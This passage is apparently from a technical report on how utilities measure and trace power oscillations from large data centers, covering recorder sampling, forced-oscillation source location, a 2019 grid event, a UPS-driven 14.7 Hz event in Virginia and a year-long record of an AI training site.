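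A load oscillation may be too small to trigger a recorder. At the Texas mine, a 50 MW oscillation around 320 MW would have raised the current by only about 8% at each peak, assuming steady voltage. Chatterjee (2026) says in *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* that recorders can be set to trigger on oscillations, but that this is usually difficult. Ordinary changes in load fill the recorder's memory if the threshold is too low, and the recorder misses an oscillation that lasts for hours if the threshold is too high.

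Sampling rates vary between recorders. A NERC standard, PRC-028-1, calls for at least 64 samples a cycle, or 3,840 a second, at power plants that use inverters, such as wind and solar farms. As of March 2026, Chatterjee knew of no equivalent guideline for data centers.

Power-quality meters measure voltage dips, waveform distortion and flicker, the voltage variation that makes lamps brighten and dim. Most do not divide oscillations into the narrow frequency bands that utilities' new limits use. If a meter can export its raw samples, however, an analyst can do that calculation separately. Ou and colleagues recommend this as an alternative to improving PMUs.

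Meter location matters as well as speed. ESIG's *Large Load Disturbance Events* calls for high-resolution metering at each facility rather than only on the feeders, which several customers may share.

### Recording the waveform continuously

A continuous recorder needs no trigger, but it produces far more data than a PMU. A three-phase connection needs at least six channels, three for voltage and three for current. The figures in the table are based on an assumed two bytes per waveform sample and eight per phasor, without compression or time stamps.

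| Continuous six-channel record | Rate on each channel | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| PMU | 30 phasors a second | 0.12 GB |
| Waveform at the Texas recorder's rate | 1,200 samples a second | 1.2 GB |
| Waveform at the rate for wind and solar plants | 3,840 samples a second | 4.0 GB |
| Waveform at 10 kHz | 10,000 samples a second | 10.4 GB |

Ninety days of one site's data at 3,840 samples a second would take up about 360 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. Sending data from many substations to one place is harder. In a Dominion Energy pilot that Chatterjee and colleagues describe, 66 substations recorded 16 samples a cycle and produced about 3.9 TB a day, which a single one-gigabit link would take nearly nine hours to carry. Each substation averaged about 59 GB a day, compared with about 1 GB for a six-channel record at that rate, so the substations must have recorded more channels, used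 more bytes per sample, or both.

Hybrid designs keep the full waveform at the substation and send only part of it. In one version, the recorder sends a short extract when it detects a disturbance. A recently standardized protocol can fit these extracts into the spare capacity of a link that already carries phasor data. Researchers have tested this mainly on faults, although Chatterjee and colleagues suggest it could also work for oscillations.

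In another version, a computer at the substation calculates power from the waveform and measures how much the power oscillates in each frequency band. It sends the control center only the frequency, size and duration of any oscillation, and raises an alarm if the oscillation persists. Sending ten four-byte numbers every second would produce about 3.5 MB of data a day. A data center could run the same calculation on its own feeders and correct an oscillation before it exceeds the utility's limit. Companies offer such systems, but researchers and utilities are still testing them.

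### Recording a training run

A PMU is usually enough to measure the basic rhythm of training, because most iterations repeat at 0.1 to 1 Hz, well within the accurate range of both classes. If a load jumps between 94 and 106 MW at 0.4 Hz, an M-class PMU can accurately measure the components at that frequency and its multiples up to 4.8 Hz. An analyst can use the relative sizes of these components to estimate how much of each iteration the site spends at high power. A ten-minute record can separate a steady 0.4 Hz rhythm from one at 0.402 Hz, so small changes in iteration time would also be visible.

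The common time stamp is useful if a developer spreads one training job over several data centers. Power draw at those sites should then swing at the same frequency, with a steady delay from one site to another. PMUs could measure that delay, but the analyst would have to check where in the measurement window each device places its time stamp. Stamping the end of a ten-cycle window instead of the middle introduces an error of 83 milliseconds.

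A waveform recorder also captures the faster ripple within each iteration, between about 5 and 59 Hz, at its true size and frequency. It can show whether a slow oscillation in the PMU data is genuine or an alias. Instrument transformers have little effect on this range, according to Chatterjee, although they can distort the much higher frequencies at which power supplies switch. Few recordings are public, so it is hard to judge what the ripple might reveal about a particular job.

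A conventional fault recorder would probably save little of a normal training run, because nothing would trigger it. If a nearby fault triggered it, a five-second recording would contain only two 2.5-second iterations, and the fault might disturb both. Studying the run would require continuous waveform storage, at least at the substation. If a hybrid system deletes the samples after calculating its summaries, an investigator cannot search them later for a pattern that the software was not set to detect.

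## Forced oscillations and how their source is found

A PMU record may show that the power on a line is swinging at 0.4 Hz but not where the swing started. The cause could be a data center's training cycle, a faulty power plant, or the grid's own response to a disturbance. Engineers have to rule out the other causes before they can link the swing to one site.

### Forced and natural oscillations

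The generators on a large grid behave somewhat like weights joined by springs. After a disturbance, such as the loss of a line, groups of generators swing against each other in patterns called modes, each with its own frequency. Modes that involve distant regions usually have frequencies between 0.1 and 0.7 Hz.

The damping ratio measures how quickly the swings die away. At a ratio of 12.9%, each swing is about 44% as large as the one before. At 3%, it is about 83% as large, and 15% of the original swing remains after ten cycles. At zero, a natural oscillation can continue indefinitely, and below zero it grows.

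A forced oscillation has a periodic outside source, such as a valve or a load that keeps switching, and it lasts as long as the source does. It can occur even on a grid with good damping. Operators can improve poor damping by reducing power flows on long lines or retuning generator controls, but to stop a forced oscillation they need to correct or disconnect the source, as the book *Power System Oscillations* explains.

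Resonance occurs when the source's frequency is close to that of a mode. In the standard model of a forced oscillator, the grid's response to a swing, relative to its response to a very slow swing of the same size, is

$$G=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)^2+(2\zeta r)^2}}$$

where $r$ is the source's frequency divided by the mode's, and $\zeta$ is the damping ratio. When the frequencies match, $G$ is $1/(2\zeta)$, which is 3.9 at 12.9% damping and 16.7 at 3%. If the source is 10% slower than a mode with 3% damping, $G$ falls to about 5.

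*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* applies this model to two areas joined by a tie line. With its figures for New England, a load swinging 6 MW above and below its average, exactly at the frequency of a mode with 3% damping, would make the tie-line power swing by about 64 MW in each direction. At 10% damping, the swing would be 19 MW.

According to NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), strong resonance occurs only when the source's frequency is close to the mode's, the mode is poorly damped, and the source is located where the grid participates strongly in the mode. NERC gives the dominant modes as 0.16 to 0.33 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronized grid that covers most of eastern North America, 0.24 to 0.42 Hz in the West, and 0.6 to 0.75 Hz in Texas. The 0.4 Hz swing in the earlier example falls only in the western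 range. A load that switches on and off at 0.22 Hz could still excite a Texas mode, because its third harmonic is at 0.66 Hz.

### The event of January 11, 2019

One faulty power plant in Florida made the whole Eastern Interconnection oscillate for about 18 minutes. A connection to a voltage transformer failed, so a steam turbine's controls underestimated its electrical output. The controls responded as if the turbine were about to overspeed and closed its steam valves. Each time the valves reopened, the controls detected the same false imbalance and closed them again, about every four seconds (0.25 Hz).

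The turbine's output swung by about 200 MW from peak to peak, and power flows in New England swung by about 50 MW. The source oscillated at the frequency of a system mode, 0.24 to 0.25 Hz, and was located where it could strongly excite that mode. These are two of the three conditions for strong resonance. The third is poor damping, but this mode was well damped, which limited the effect.

While the turbine was oscillating, FNET/GridEye, a wide-area network of frequency sensors, gave a damping ratio of only 0.16%. After the turbine disconnected, the oscillation died away at a rate corresponding to 12.9% damping. The first figure was low because the turbine kept driving the oscillation, but an operator could have mistaken it for a sign that the grid was close to instability.

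Grid operators noticed the oscillation quickly but struggled to find its source. Their shared hotline was out of service, so they called one another individually, and some passed on wrong information. At least one took generating units off automatic control, which did not help, and several considered shutting down larger units for safety. The plant's own staff ended the event by disconnecting the turbine. The other operators did not confirm the source until several hours later.

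The voltage swing at one 230 kV substation grew from about 4 to 8 kV while the turbine's power swing stayed the same size, and this remains unexplained. A generator far from Florida kept oscillating for about ten seconds after the turbine disconnected. NERC attributed this to poorly tuned voltage controls, and the extra oscillation initially distorted its estimate of the grid's damping.

An event on November 27, 2016, had a weaker effect. According to slides from NASPI (2018), a North American group that promotes synchrophasors, a source in Georgia oscillated at about 0.7 Hz, close to a mode at 0.67 Hz. The resonance was mild because that mode was well damped and Georgia was not a sensitive location for it.

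### Detecting an oscillation

A common alarm measures the energy in one frequency band. Software filters the signal to keep only changes in that band, for example between 0.1 and 1 Hz, then squares the result and averages it over perhaps a minute. It sounds an alarm if the square root of that average, the RMS value, exceeds a threshold. *Synchrophasor-Based Monitoring, Analysis & Mitigation of Large Data Centre Load Impacts* (Khan, Vadivel and Ashton, 2026) describes a GE Vernova product that has separate alarms for each band, one for an oscillation's size and one for its damping.

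Sudden changes can set off these alarms because a single step contains energy at many frequencies. A steady 12 MW swing at 0.4 Hz has an RMS value of 4.2 MW. If a load drops by 60 MW and stays there, an ideal filter for 0.1 to 1 Hz gives an RMS value of 5.2 MW over a one-minute window, so the single drop looks larger than the continuous oscillation. Requiring the signal to stay high for several minutes removes most such alarms but delays alarms for real oscillations.

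A spectral detector looks for a narrow peak above the background. In a ten-minute record, a steady forced oscillation produces a peak only about 0.0017 Hz wide, the narrowest that a record of that length can resolve. A natural mode at 0.25 Hz with 12.9% damping produces a much wider peak, about 0.065 Hz across. Peaks at exact multiples of one frequency also suggest a switching source.

Random noise produces peaks too. The chance that noise exceeds $k$ times its average power at any one frequency is about $e^{-k}$. A ten-minute record has roughly 990 distinct frequencies between 0.1 and 1.75 Hz. If the software checks a new record every ten minutes and the threshold is ten times the average, noise alone will cause about six alarms a day. A threshold of 20 times the average would reduce that to about one every nine years, but the detector would miss weaker oscillations.

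The width of a peak can also make it hard to tell a forced oscillation from a natural mode. In a ten-minute record, a natural mode at 0.4 Hz with a damping ratio of 0.2% would look as narrow as a forced oscillation. A training job with an uneven rhythm could look like a natural mode. Ko and Zhu assume in their model of training that iteration times vary randomly by about 10%. At 0.4 Hz, that would give a peak about 0.025 Hz wide, the same as a mode with 3% damping. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues describe data-center swings in Virginia that at first looked like a stability problem but came from the load's cycling.

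### Comparing size and phase

Engineers often start by looking for the place with the largest swings. FNET/GridEye's readings from the 2019 event show why this is useful but not conclusive:

| Sensor | Swing in voltage angle (degrees) | Phase of the swing (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, Florida | 9.3 | −64 |
| Norcross, Georgia | 3.4 | −72 |
| Fulton, New York | 2.2 | 1 |
| Newport News, Virginia | 1.8 | −57 |

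The swing was largest in Florida, where the faulty plant was, but it did not shrink steadily with distance. New York had a larger swing than Virginia, which is much closer to Florida. Strong resonance can even make a distant generator swing more than the source does.

Phase was even less helpful for finding the source. In 2019, New York and Georgia had the most extreme phases, and Florida, where the source was, fell between them. If the oscillation had simply spread outward, Florida would have swung first.

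Phase comparisons also depend on accurate clocks. The 83-millisecond error from mismatched PMU time stamps shifts the phase of a 0.4 Hz oscillation by 12°. At 14.7 Hz, the same error is more than a full cycle.

If PMUs are sparse, the largest recorded swing may be at the PMU nearest the source rather than at the source itself. On a radial line, which connects to the rest of the grid at only one end, a source also makes the voltage swing for customers farther along the line. Their voltage may swing as much as the source's, so engineers need to measure each customer's current or power to identify the source.

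### Following the oscillation energy

The dissipating energy flow method uses the sign of a calculated quantity instead of the size of the swings. For the line from bus $i$ to bus $j$, the calculation is

$$W_{ij}=\int\left(\Delta P_{ij}\,d\Delta\theta_i+\frac{\Delta Q_{ij}}{V_i}\,d\Delta V_i\right)$$

Here $P_{ij}$ and $Q_{ij}$ are the active and reactive power leaving bus $i$ on the line, $V_i$ and $\theta_i$ are the magnitude and angle of the voltage at bus $i$, and $\Delta$ marks the oscillating part of each quantity. $W_{ij}$ rises and falls within every cycle, so analysts look at its trend. An upward trend means that oscillation energy is flowing from $i$ toward $j$, and a downward trend means the reverse. Tracing this flow backward along the lines should lead to the source.

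Oscillation energy is separate from the energy a customer is billed for. A data center can draw 100 MW from the grid while sending oscillation energy into it, because its changing demand sustains the oscillation.

The earlier three-bus grid has a power plant at A, a town at B, a data center at C and identical lines between them. The data center's demand swings 6 MW above and below 100 MW at 0.4 Hz. For simplicity, the example assumes that the voltage is constant and that the frequency at all three buses swings together by 0.1 Hz in each direction. Only the part of the power swing in step with the frequency then affects the trend in $W$. The table counts power flowing into the grid as positive.

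| Site | Power swing in each direction (MW) | Part in step with frequency (MW) | Trend in $W$ (MW × radians per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center at C | 6.0 | +3.0 | +0.94 |
| Power plant at A | 6.0 | −2.9 | −0.91 |
| Town at B | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.03 |

The power plant's output swings as much as the data center's demand, so comparing the sizes of the swings cannot identify the source. The sign of the oscillation energy flow at each site shows that the source is the data center, which supplies the energy that the other two sites absorb.

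With only one PMU, the source on the same grid can be misidentified. Some of the oscillation energy travels from C to A through the town's bus, B. If the only PMU is on the line between A and B, it shows energy arriving from B, and the town looks like the source. A second PMU on the line between B and C would correct the mistake. On a radial line, a PMU at the grid end can show that the source is somewhere along the line, but not which customer it is.

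Clock errors matter less for this method than for phase comparisons, because each calculation uses power and voltage from the same place and usually the same PMU. The PMU must still align the two signals. If its frequency reading is one report late at 30 reports a second, the phase error is 5° at 0.4 Hz, which does not change the answer in the example, but 176° at 14.7 Hz, which would reverse the sign.

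The method also relies on simplified models of lines and loads. Resistance can appear to add or remove oscillation energy in the calculation, and a generator with badly tuned controls can look like a second source. Krajacic and colleagues mention a newer version called complex dissipating energy flow. Ko and Zhu (2026), in *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads*, list two other approaches, one based on effective impedance and the other on measured data.

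### The cross-spectral method

Osipov, Konstantinopoulos and Chow do a similar energy calculation in the frequency domain. Their method compares two signals at each frequency and measures how closely they move together. Leaving out the reactive-power part, the calculation is essentially

$$S_{ij}(f)=\mathrm{Re}\left[P_{ij}(f)\,F_i^*(f)\right]$$

where $P_{ij}(f)$ and $F_i(f)$ are the components of the line's power and the bus's grid frequency that oscillate at frequency $f$. Each is a complex number that contains a size and a phase, and the star reverses the sign of the phase. A positive result means that oscillation energy is leaving bus $i$ on that line.

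In the example, the data center's power into the grid is $3.0+5.2j$ MW and the frequency swing is 0.1 Hz. Their product is $0.30+0.52j$, which has a positive real part. For the power plant, the product is $-0.29-0.52j$. The imaginary parts cancel between the two sites and represent energy that the plant's rotating machinery stores and returns in every cycle.

The analyst does not need a separate filter for each oscillation, and a single spectrum can cover the fundamental frequency of a training load's oscillation and its harmonics. Averaging several segments of the record reduces noise but also reduces frequency resolution. Five two-minute segments can separate oscillations about 0.008 Hz apart, compared with 0.0017 Hz for one ten-minute record. The method works poorly on brief events or when the frequency drifts between segments. Sparse PMUs, radial lines and misaligned signals cause the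 same problems as in the energy-flow method.

Both methods become less reliable for fast oscillations. *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (2026) reports that the usual phasor model is unreliable above about 10 Hz. Unwanted waveform components at 15, 45 and 75 Hz can all appear as a 15 Hz oscillation in PMU data. Applying a source-location formula to such data could give a clear but wrong answer.

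### Dominion's 14.7 Hz event

One summer night, the voltage in a part of Virginia with many data centers oscillated at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz for about two hours. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) report that staff at three substations noticed flickering. The largest recorded swings were in the data-center area.

The local grid ran mainly at 115 kV and had a 267 MW hydroelectric plant, two solar plants and three substations that served data centers. Shortly after 2 a.m., four hydro units went offline, and the oscillation followed. It stopped soon after 3:58 a.m., when a nearby voltage-regulating device began to absorb 71 MVAr of reactive power. The timing suggests that grid conditions affected the oscillation, but it does not identify the source.

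The PMUs reported 30 times a second, so a 15.3 Hz oscillation would have looked the same as one at 14.7 Hz. A fault recorder at one of the data-center substations had triggered and saved six minutes of waveforms, which the engineers could use to check for this aliasing. Another data-center substation had no measurements, and the utility did not know how customers had set their UPS controls.

An early sign of trouble was that the voltage varied more between 10 and 12 Hz before the event than during it. Cheerla and Yogarathnam explain that a mode at 10 to 11 Hz gradually lost its damping and turned into the sustained oscillation. An energy alarm set only for 14 to 15 Hz would have missed this sign. An alarm for any sharp peak would have produced false alarms, because peaks at 1 Hz and its multiples were present both before and during the event.

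During the event, the oscillation frequency drifted from 14.8 to 14.6 Hz as the voltage recovered, so the average spectrum had a broad peak with two tops instead of a narrow line. An analyst could easily have mistaken this peak for two separate oscillations.

The facility's owner confirmed that the input stages of its UPS units caused the oscillation. The oscillation therefore began as an instability in the data center's own controls, although it affected the rest of the grid as an outside source would. It came from power equipment, not AI training, so an oscillation at a data center does not by itself show that the site is training a model.

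UPS controls can cause oscillations because they are designed to keep the servers' power constant. When the voltage falls, the UPS draws more current, whereas an ordinary resistor draws less. Engineers call this negative resistance, and it can feed an oscillation instead of damping it. *Sub-Synchronous Control Interaction Risk of Large Data Center Loads* (2026) used a detailed model to test motors, motor drives, lighting and servers supplied through a UPS. Only the double-conversion UPS, which converts all the incoming power to direct current and back, showed negative resistance.

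Control problems can also occur at lower frequencies. *Dynamic Modeling of Data Center Computing Loads for Power System Studies* (2026) reports simulations in which UPS and server power-supply controls amplified load changes at 6 Hz. The simulations showed a similar resonance at 3 Hz when the UPS was bypassed and the grid connection was weak.

In *Data Center Power System Architectures and Modeling Considerations*, Shah describes a measured oscillation that Meta experienced in 2018 and resolved in 2020. The waveform contained components at 49 and 71 Hz, the sidebands that an 11 Hz oscillation produces on a 60 Hz grid. Meta now specifies the electrical impedance of its equipment to prevent a repeat.

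An oscillation in the frequency range of training cycles may not involve a data center. In *Analysis of Generator Forced Oscillations During MOD 25 Testing Exploiting Wavelets*, Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues describe a 1.5 Hz forced oscillation that began at a Dominion power plant during a reactive power test.

### Simulations of AI loads

The 2019 oscillation was measured across an interconnection, but a power plant caused it. The evidence that AI training could cause a similar oscillation comes from calculations and simulations. Swings in this table are peak to peak unless noted.

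| Study | Test grid | Data-center load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and Zhu | Western North America, 179 buses, 60.8 GW | Seven 1 GW sites; 20% of each is varying AI load | Grid frequency swings by up to 0.2 Hz, or over 0.4 Hz with half the generator inertia |
| Krajacic and colleagues | Four buses with a weak connection | One 150 MW site | Voltage becomes unstable when the load's swing rises from 140 to 160 MW |
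| Krajacic and colleagues | Two areas, with a mode near 0.6 Hz | One site that swings by 100 MW | A 0.2 Hz load excites the mode through its third harmonic |
| Krajacic and colleagues | Five areas, 14 generators | One site at each of three sensitive buses | Largest swing before instability is 124 to 434 MW, depending on the bus |
| *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* | New England, 39 buses, 6.1 GW | H100 accelerators in one synchronized job | At resonance, 66,900 accelerators shift the frequency by 0.05 Hz in each direction with 3% damping; 222,900 with 10% |

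Ko and Zhu's results probably overstate the danger to a healthy grid. Their western test grid already had unstable modes at 0.85, 1.06 and 1.44 Hz before they added any AI load. Replacing seven generators with renewable plants lowered the grid's inertia but made the swings smaller, because removing the unstable mode near 1 Hz mattered more than the lost inertia. By contrast, the main mode of the Eastern grid had 12.9% damping in 2019.

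In the four-bus study, a large enough load swing made the voltage collapse even though the mode had a damping ratio of nearly 25%. The weak connection could not support the voltage at the peaks of demand. To cause the collapse, the site's load had to swing between about 70 and 230 MW, which is proportionally far more than the 12 MW swing of the 100 MW site in the earlier example.

A developer could reduce resonance by changing the length of an iteration. If harmonics are ignored, the calculated limit for the New England grid with 5% damping rises from 111,500 accelerators at 1.67 seconds per iteration to 423,500 at two seconds. The calculation covers only one mode, and a real grid has several, so the new iteration time could be close to the period of another.

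In *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads*, Kwon, Mukherjee and Adetola (2025) of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory added three data centers to a 68-bus test grid. Their loads were more realistic, with some of the demand based on records from an MIT computing cluster. In one case, a site's load kept oscillating by nearly 20% from peak to peak. They propose indicators that operators could use to track stress around a group of data centers in real time. These measure how strongly the grid responds but do not locate the source of an oscillation.

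The effects of two data centers can also nearly cancel each other out. When Krajacic and colleagues placed two synchronized sites in the same area, the voltage swing at a nearby bus roughly doubled. When one site ran half an oscillation cycle behind the other, the swing fell to about 3% of what a single site caused. A PMU at that bus would show almost no oscillation, although PMUs at the two points of interconnection would still record the swings in both loads. In their newer study, Ko and Zhu found that shifting the same total fluctuation toward less sensitive parts of a grid substantially reduced the overall oscillation.

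## One training facility in Virginia observed for a year

Engineers at Dominion Energy and a researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York analyzed about a year of phasor data from a 100 MW AI data center in Virginia. The data start in June 2024, when the site first drew power. Cheerla and Yogarathnam list 19 published sets of field evidence on large computing loads, and this is the only one they describe as a roughly year-long record.

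The team has published two papers on the site. In the first, from July 2026, Mishra and colleagues call it just a data center. The second, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, November 2026), identifies it as an AI training load. It does not explain how the team knows this, though a utility can learn a site's purpose from its customer.

### Alarms after a line outage

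One evening in July 2025, a 230 kV line went out of service in a part of Dominion's territory with many data centers and no power plants. The area normally received power by two routes, and the outage left a single line to supply it. Power on that line swung by 10 to 15 MW, and an alarm set at 90% of the line's thermal limit repeatedly sounded and cleared.

The alarm was intermittent partly because SCADA was too slow to follow the swings, which repeated every 2.5 seconds. *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis* (Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dominion's SCADA history has a transformer reading about every four seconds.

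At first, the outage seemed to have made the system unstable. This was plausible because power-electronic controls can become unstable on a weak grid connection, and Dominion had already traced a 14.7 Hz oscillation to a data center's UPS units.

### From waveform samples to phasors

The data came from fault recorders at four substations, including the data center's. Each recorder takes 4,800 samples a second, filters them and reduces them to 960 a second, then calculates 60 phasors a second. The engineers kept 30 phasors a second for their study, which reduced the 12,000 samples of each waveform in a 2.5-second swing to 75 phasors.

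This processing probably weakened the swings only slightly. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2026), in *On PMU Adequacy for Wideband Dynamics Tracking Beyond Attenuation Assumptions*, tested the 60-per-second phasors from a Dominion fault recorder at a solar plant. The recorder weakened oscillations even less than a two-cycle filter that has almost no effect up to 30 Hz. They also point out that a phasor filter weakens the waveform's background noise by the same proportion as an oscillation, so a weakened oscillation can still stand out. Filtering is therefore less of an obstacle to detecting fast oscillations than to measuring their size, although aliasing can still occur.

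### Tracing the swings to one load

The engineers first compared the frequencies in the line's active power before and after the outage and found new peaks at 0.40 Hz and its multiples. Oscillations on Dominion's grid often involve voltage and reactive power, but these were mostly in active power, so the engineers used active power to search for the source.

They then measured how strongly each line and load took part in the swings at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 Hz. The data center has two supplies, Load 1 and Load 2, which usually share its demand equally. Load 2 was swinging strongly, but Load 1 was not swinging at all. Older measurements of electrical current showed that this was because the site had temporarily moved demand from Load 1 to Load 2 that July.

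The engineers could not prove from the size of the swings that Load 2 was the source, since a line feeding the area swung about as much. They therefore used a version of the cross-spectral method that compares power with voltage. When a load drives a swing, the local voltage falls as the load draws more power. When the swing comes from elsewhere, an ordinary load tends to draw more power as the voltage rises, and a load with electronic controls may hold its power steady. The engineers identified Load 2 as the source at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz from the relationship between voltage and power. They used voltage magnitude rather than angle because clock errors can distort angles.

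### Why the outage looked like the cause

A spectrogram charts how the strength of each frequency changes over time. The engineers made 24-hour spectrograms for the line and Load 2. Load 2 had the same pattern before and after the outage, which occurred at about 6:05 p.m. The line also carried a weaker version of the swings before the outage.

Losing the other route had concentrated the swings on one line. For example, if each route had carried half of a 12 MW swing, the swing on the remaining line would have doubled from 6 to 12 MW. Mishra and colleagues warn that a standard energy alarm would probably have wrongly flagged the increase as instability.

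The load happened to stop swinging briefly just before the outage, so an engineer who compared only the minutes before and after would have seen the swings begin when the line was lost and could have wrongly blamed the outage. The full day's record showed that the swings were part of the data center's normal duty cycle.

The engineers also checked the nearest power plant on the 230 kV network, which has four identical turbines and a capacity of 700 MW. They used proper orthogonal decomposition, which finds the pattern behind most of the variation in a group of signals and calculates how much of that pattern each signal contains. The main pattern was the data center's swing, and the turbines' signals contained almost none of it. At the 500 kV substation between the data center and the wider grid, the swing split among two transformers and three other lines, so only a small fraction reached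 each one.

### Three patterns in one year

To check whether July was typical, the engineers extended the analysis back to June 2024. At 30 phasors a second, a year contains nearly 950 million readings of each signal, too many to analyze in full, so they used averages already stored in Dominion's database. These keep most of the detail below 1 Hz. For example, half-second averages would preserve about 98% of a swing's amplitude at 0.2 Hz, 94% at 0.4 Hz and 81% at 0.7 Hz.

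The analysis used current instead of power because the two rise and fall together when voltage is nearly constant. At 230 kV, a 12 MW swing changes the current by about 30 amperes.

| Main frequency | Time per cycle | When it appeared | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 Hz | 1.4 seconds | Mid-June to early September 2024 | Came with slower variations; never returned |
| 0.2 Hz | 5 seconds | Most common pattern; seen in December 2024 and again in 2025 | Frequencies drifted in December but were steady in 2025 |
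| 0.4 Hz | 2.5 seconds | Nearly a year after the site first drew power | Strong harmonics; possibly a temporary phase |

Each pattern lasted at least several days before another replaced it. The November paper includes a two-month spectrogram in which the 0.4 Hz line and its harmonic at 0.8 Hz disappear together on July 22. The utility could see these changes in its own data, without information from the site's computers.

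A short recording of the site could therefore be badly misleading. An engineer who studied it only in the summer of 2024 might have set an alarm for 0.7 Hz and never seen that pattern again. Hourly averages would have shown none of the three patterns, although Ghosh and colleagues used such averages to separate homes and businesses from data centers at 46 Dominion transformers.

The long spectrogram covers only Load 2, so a pattern that weakens or disappears there may mean only that the site moved demand to Load 1 while the computers carried on as before. Mishra and colleagues examined the combined demand of both loads on selected days, which helps to rule out that explanation for those days. A utility that monitored only one supply could mistake a transfer for the end of a training run.

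The result for the nearby turbines applies only to the 0.4 Hz pattern. The more common 0.2 Hz pattern falls within the 0.16 to 0.33 Hz range that NERC gives for the main modes of the Eastern Interconnection, so it could in principle cause a stronger response. A swing of 10 to 15 MW would still be small compared with the 200 MW swing that disturbed the whole interconnection in January 2019. Mishra and colleagues suggest that utilities may need frequency limits for each location to keep loads from exciting nearby generators.

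### How software finds the changes

The engineers found the three patterns by examining spectrograms. Their November paper describes software that finds the boundaries between patterns automatically, a task called changepoint detection. The software works in four steps.

To make the spectrogram, the software cuts the record into one-minute windows that start every 30 seconds, so a two-hour record has 239 windows. Each window contains 1,800 phasors, from which the software calculates the power at 900 frequencies. The frequencies are about 0.017 Hz apart, close enough to distinguish the three patterns easily. A change from 0.400 to 0.402 Hz would be hard to see, though a ten-minute window could reveal it.

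The software takes the natural logarithm of the power at each frequency so that the strongest frequencies don't dominate the analysis. Random noise makes the power vary from window to window, typically by about as much as its average, so a frequency that averages 100 units varies by about 100, and one that averages 1 varies by about 1. After the logarithm, both vary by about 1.3.

Many frequencies change together. For example, when the 0.4 Hz pattern stops, its harmonics stop too. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of frequencies that account for most of the variation, so a few numbers can replace the 900 for each window. A steady oscillation, however strong, contributes almost nothing to these numbers because it does not change.

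**Penalized segmentation.** The software divides the record into segments whose windows resemble one another. It chooses the division with the lowest total cost:

$$C=\sum_m\left(n_m\sum_{p=1}^{r}\log\hat\sigma_{p,m}^2+2r\log J\right)$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of windows in segment $m$, $\hat\sigma_{p,m}^2$ is the variance of component $p$ within that segment, $r$ is the number of components, and $J$ is the number of windows in the whole record. The first term is low when the windows in a segment are alike. Adding a segment never makes the best fit worse, so without the penalty in the second term the software would keep splitting the record. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) explains that too small a penalty produces changepoints from noise, while too large a penalty hides all but the biggest changes.

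With 239 windows and two components, each extra segment adds about 22 to the penalty. A split is worthwhile if, for example, it reduces one component's variance within the segments by about 9% and leaves the other's unchanged.

The software cannot try all of the more than $10^{71}$ ways to divide 239 windows into segments, so it uses an algorithm called PELT, which rules out divisions that cannot be the best. PELT still finds the exact minimum, as *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) explains.

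### How well the method worked

The team first tested the software on 1,000 artificial two-hour records, each with different random noise and a single abrupt change after 2,984 seconds. The software usually marked two changepoints a minute apart, because two overlapping windows contained data from both before and after the change. Those windows matched neither side and became a short segment of their own.

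The team scored the results with the Rand index, the share of pairs of windows that the software correctly places in the same segment or in different ones. The mean score was 0.99 out of 1. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the short extra segment, which causes the software to misclassify 278 of the 28,441 pairs, or about 1%. The test was fairly easy because the artificial data matched the method's assumption that the signal is stable between abrupt changes.

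The second test used three hours of data from the training site in mid-July 2025. A slow pattern continued throughout, while faster activity, up to 7 Hz, was intermittent. The software placed ten changepoints, one at the start and one at the end of each of the five major bursts of fast activity, and none in the quiet periods.

The team judged this result by comparing the changepoints with the spectrogram, not with a log of what the computers were doing. The test therefore shows that the software can find changes an engineer would see, but it provides little evidence about whether those changes matched events in the training software. The team also set a minimum segment length of ten minutes, so the software could not have isolated a brief checkpoint.

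These bursts were much shorter than the patterns that lasted for days. The November paper does not report running the software on the full year of data, so the software's accuracy in finding the longer patterns remains untested. The method also works only on a completed record, because it calculates the principal components from all the windows at once. An operator could use it to review last month's data but not to trigger a live alarm.

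The team also applied the method to voltage data from the 14.7 Hz event, at a data center not used for AI training. The software found the moment when activity around 10.5 Hz gave way to the main oscillation. It then marked several changepoints as the oscillation's frequency range widened without any single abrupt change. It also marked a disturbance that the team attributes to a nearby electric arc furnace. Because a changepoint in voltage data can come from a nearby facility, a site's own current is a safer signal for tracking its computing.

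### From power patterns to training jobs

The team attributes the changes at the training site to new schedules, different ways of dividing work among the chips, and changes in training settings. These causes are plausible, but neither paper matches a pattern to a particular model, job or configuration, and the team leaves grouping similar segments to future work. It is therefore unclear whether the 0.2 Hz pattern of December 2024 came from the same kind of activity as the steadier one in 2025.

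*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) offers one possible explanation for the drift. In its model, a training run has a fixed base frequency, but the actual frequency can wander because every iteration must wait for the slowest accelerator. The drift could therefore come from one run on machines whose speed varied, whereas a jump from 0.7 to 0.2 Hz would suggest a different run. But changing the number of accelerators or the amount of data per iteration could also cause a jump within a run. The five-second cycle might also span two iterations, since a job with 2.5-second iterations would produce a 0.2 Hz component if every other iteration used more power.

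Frequency alone is also a poor guide to whether a load is training. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) includes three logged training jobs whose steps took 10.1 to 16.1 seconds, or about 0.06 to 0.10 Hz, slower than any of the three patterns in Virginia. Other loads at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's campus repeated at 1.00, 3.17 and 10 Hz, and the heating unit in a printer produced regular peaks starting at 1.4 Hz. Those loads were intermittent, while the training job kept the same set of frequencies in all eleven periods the study compared.

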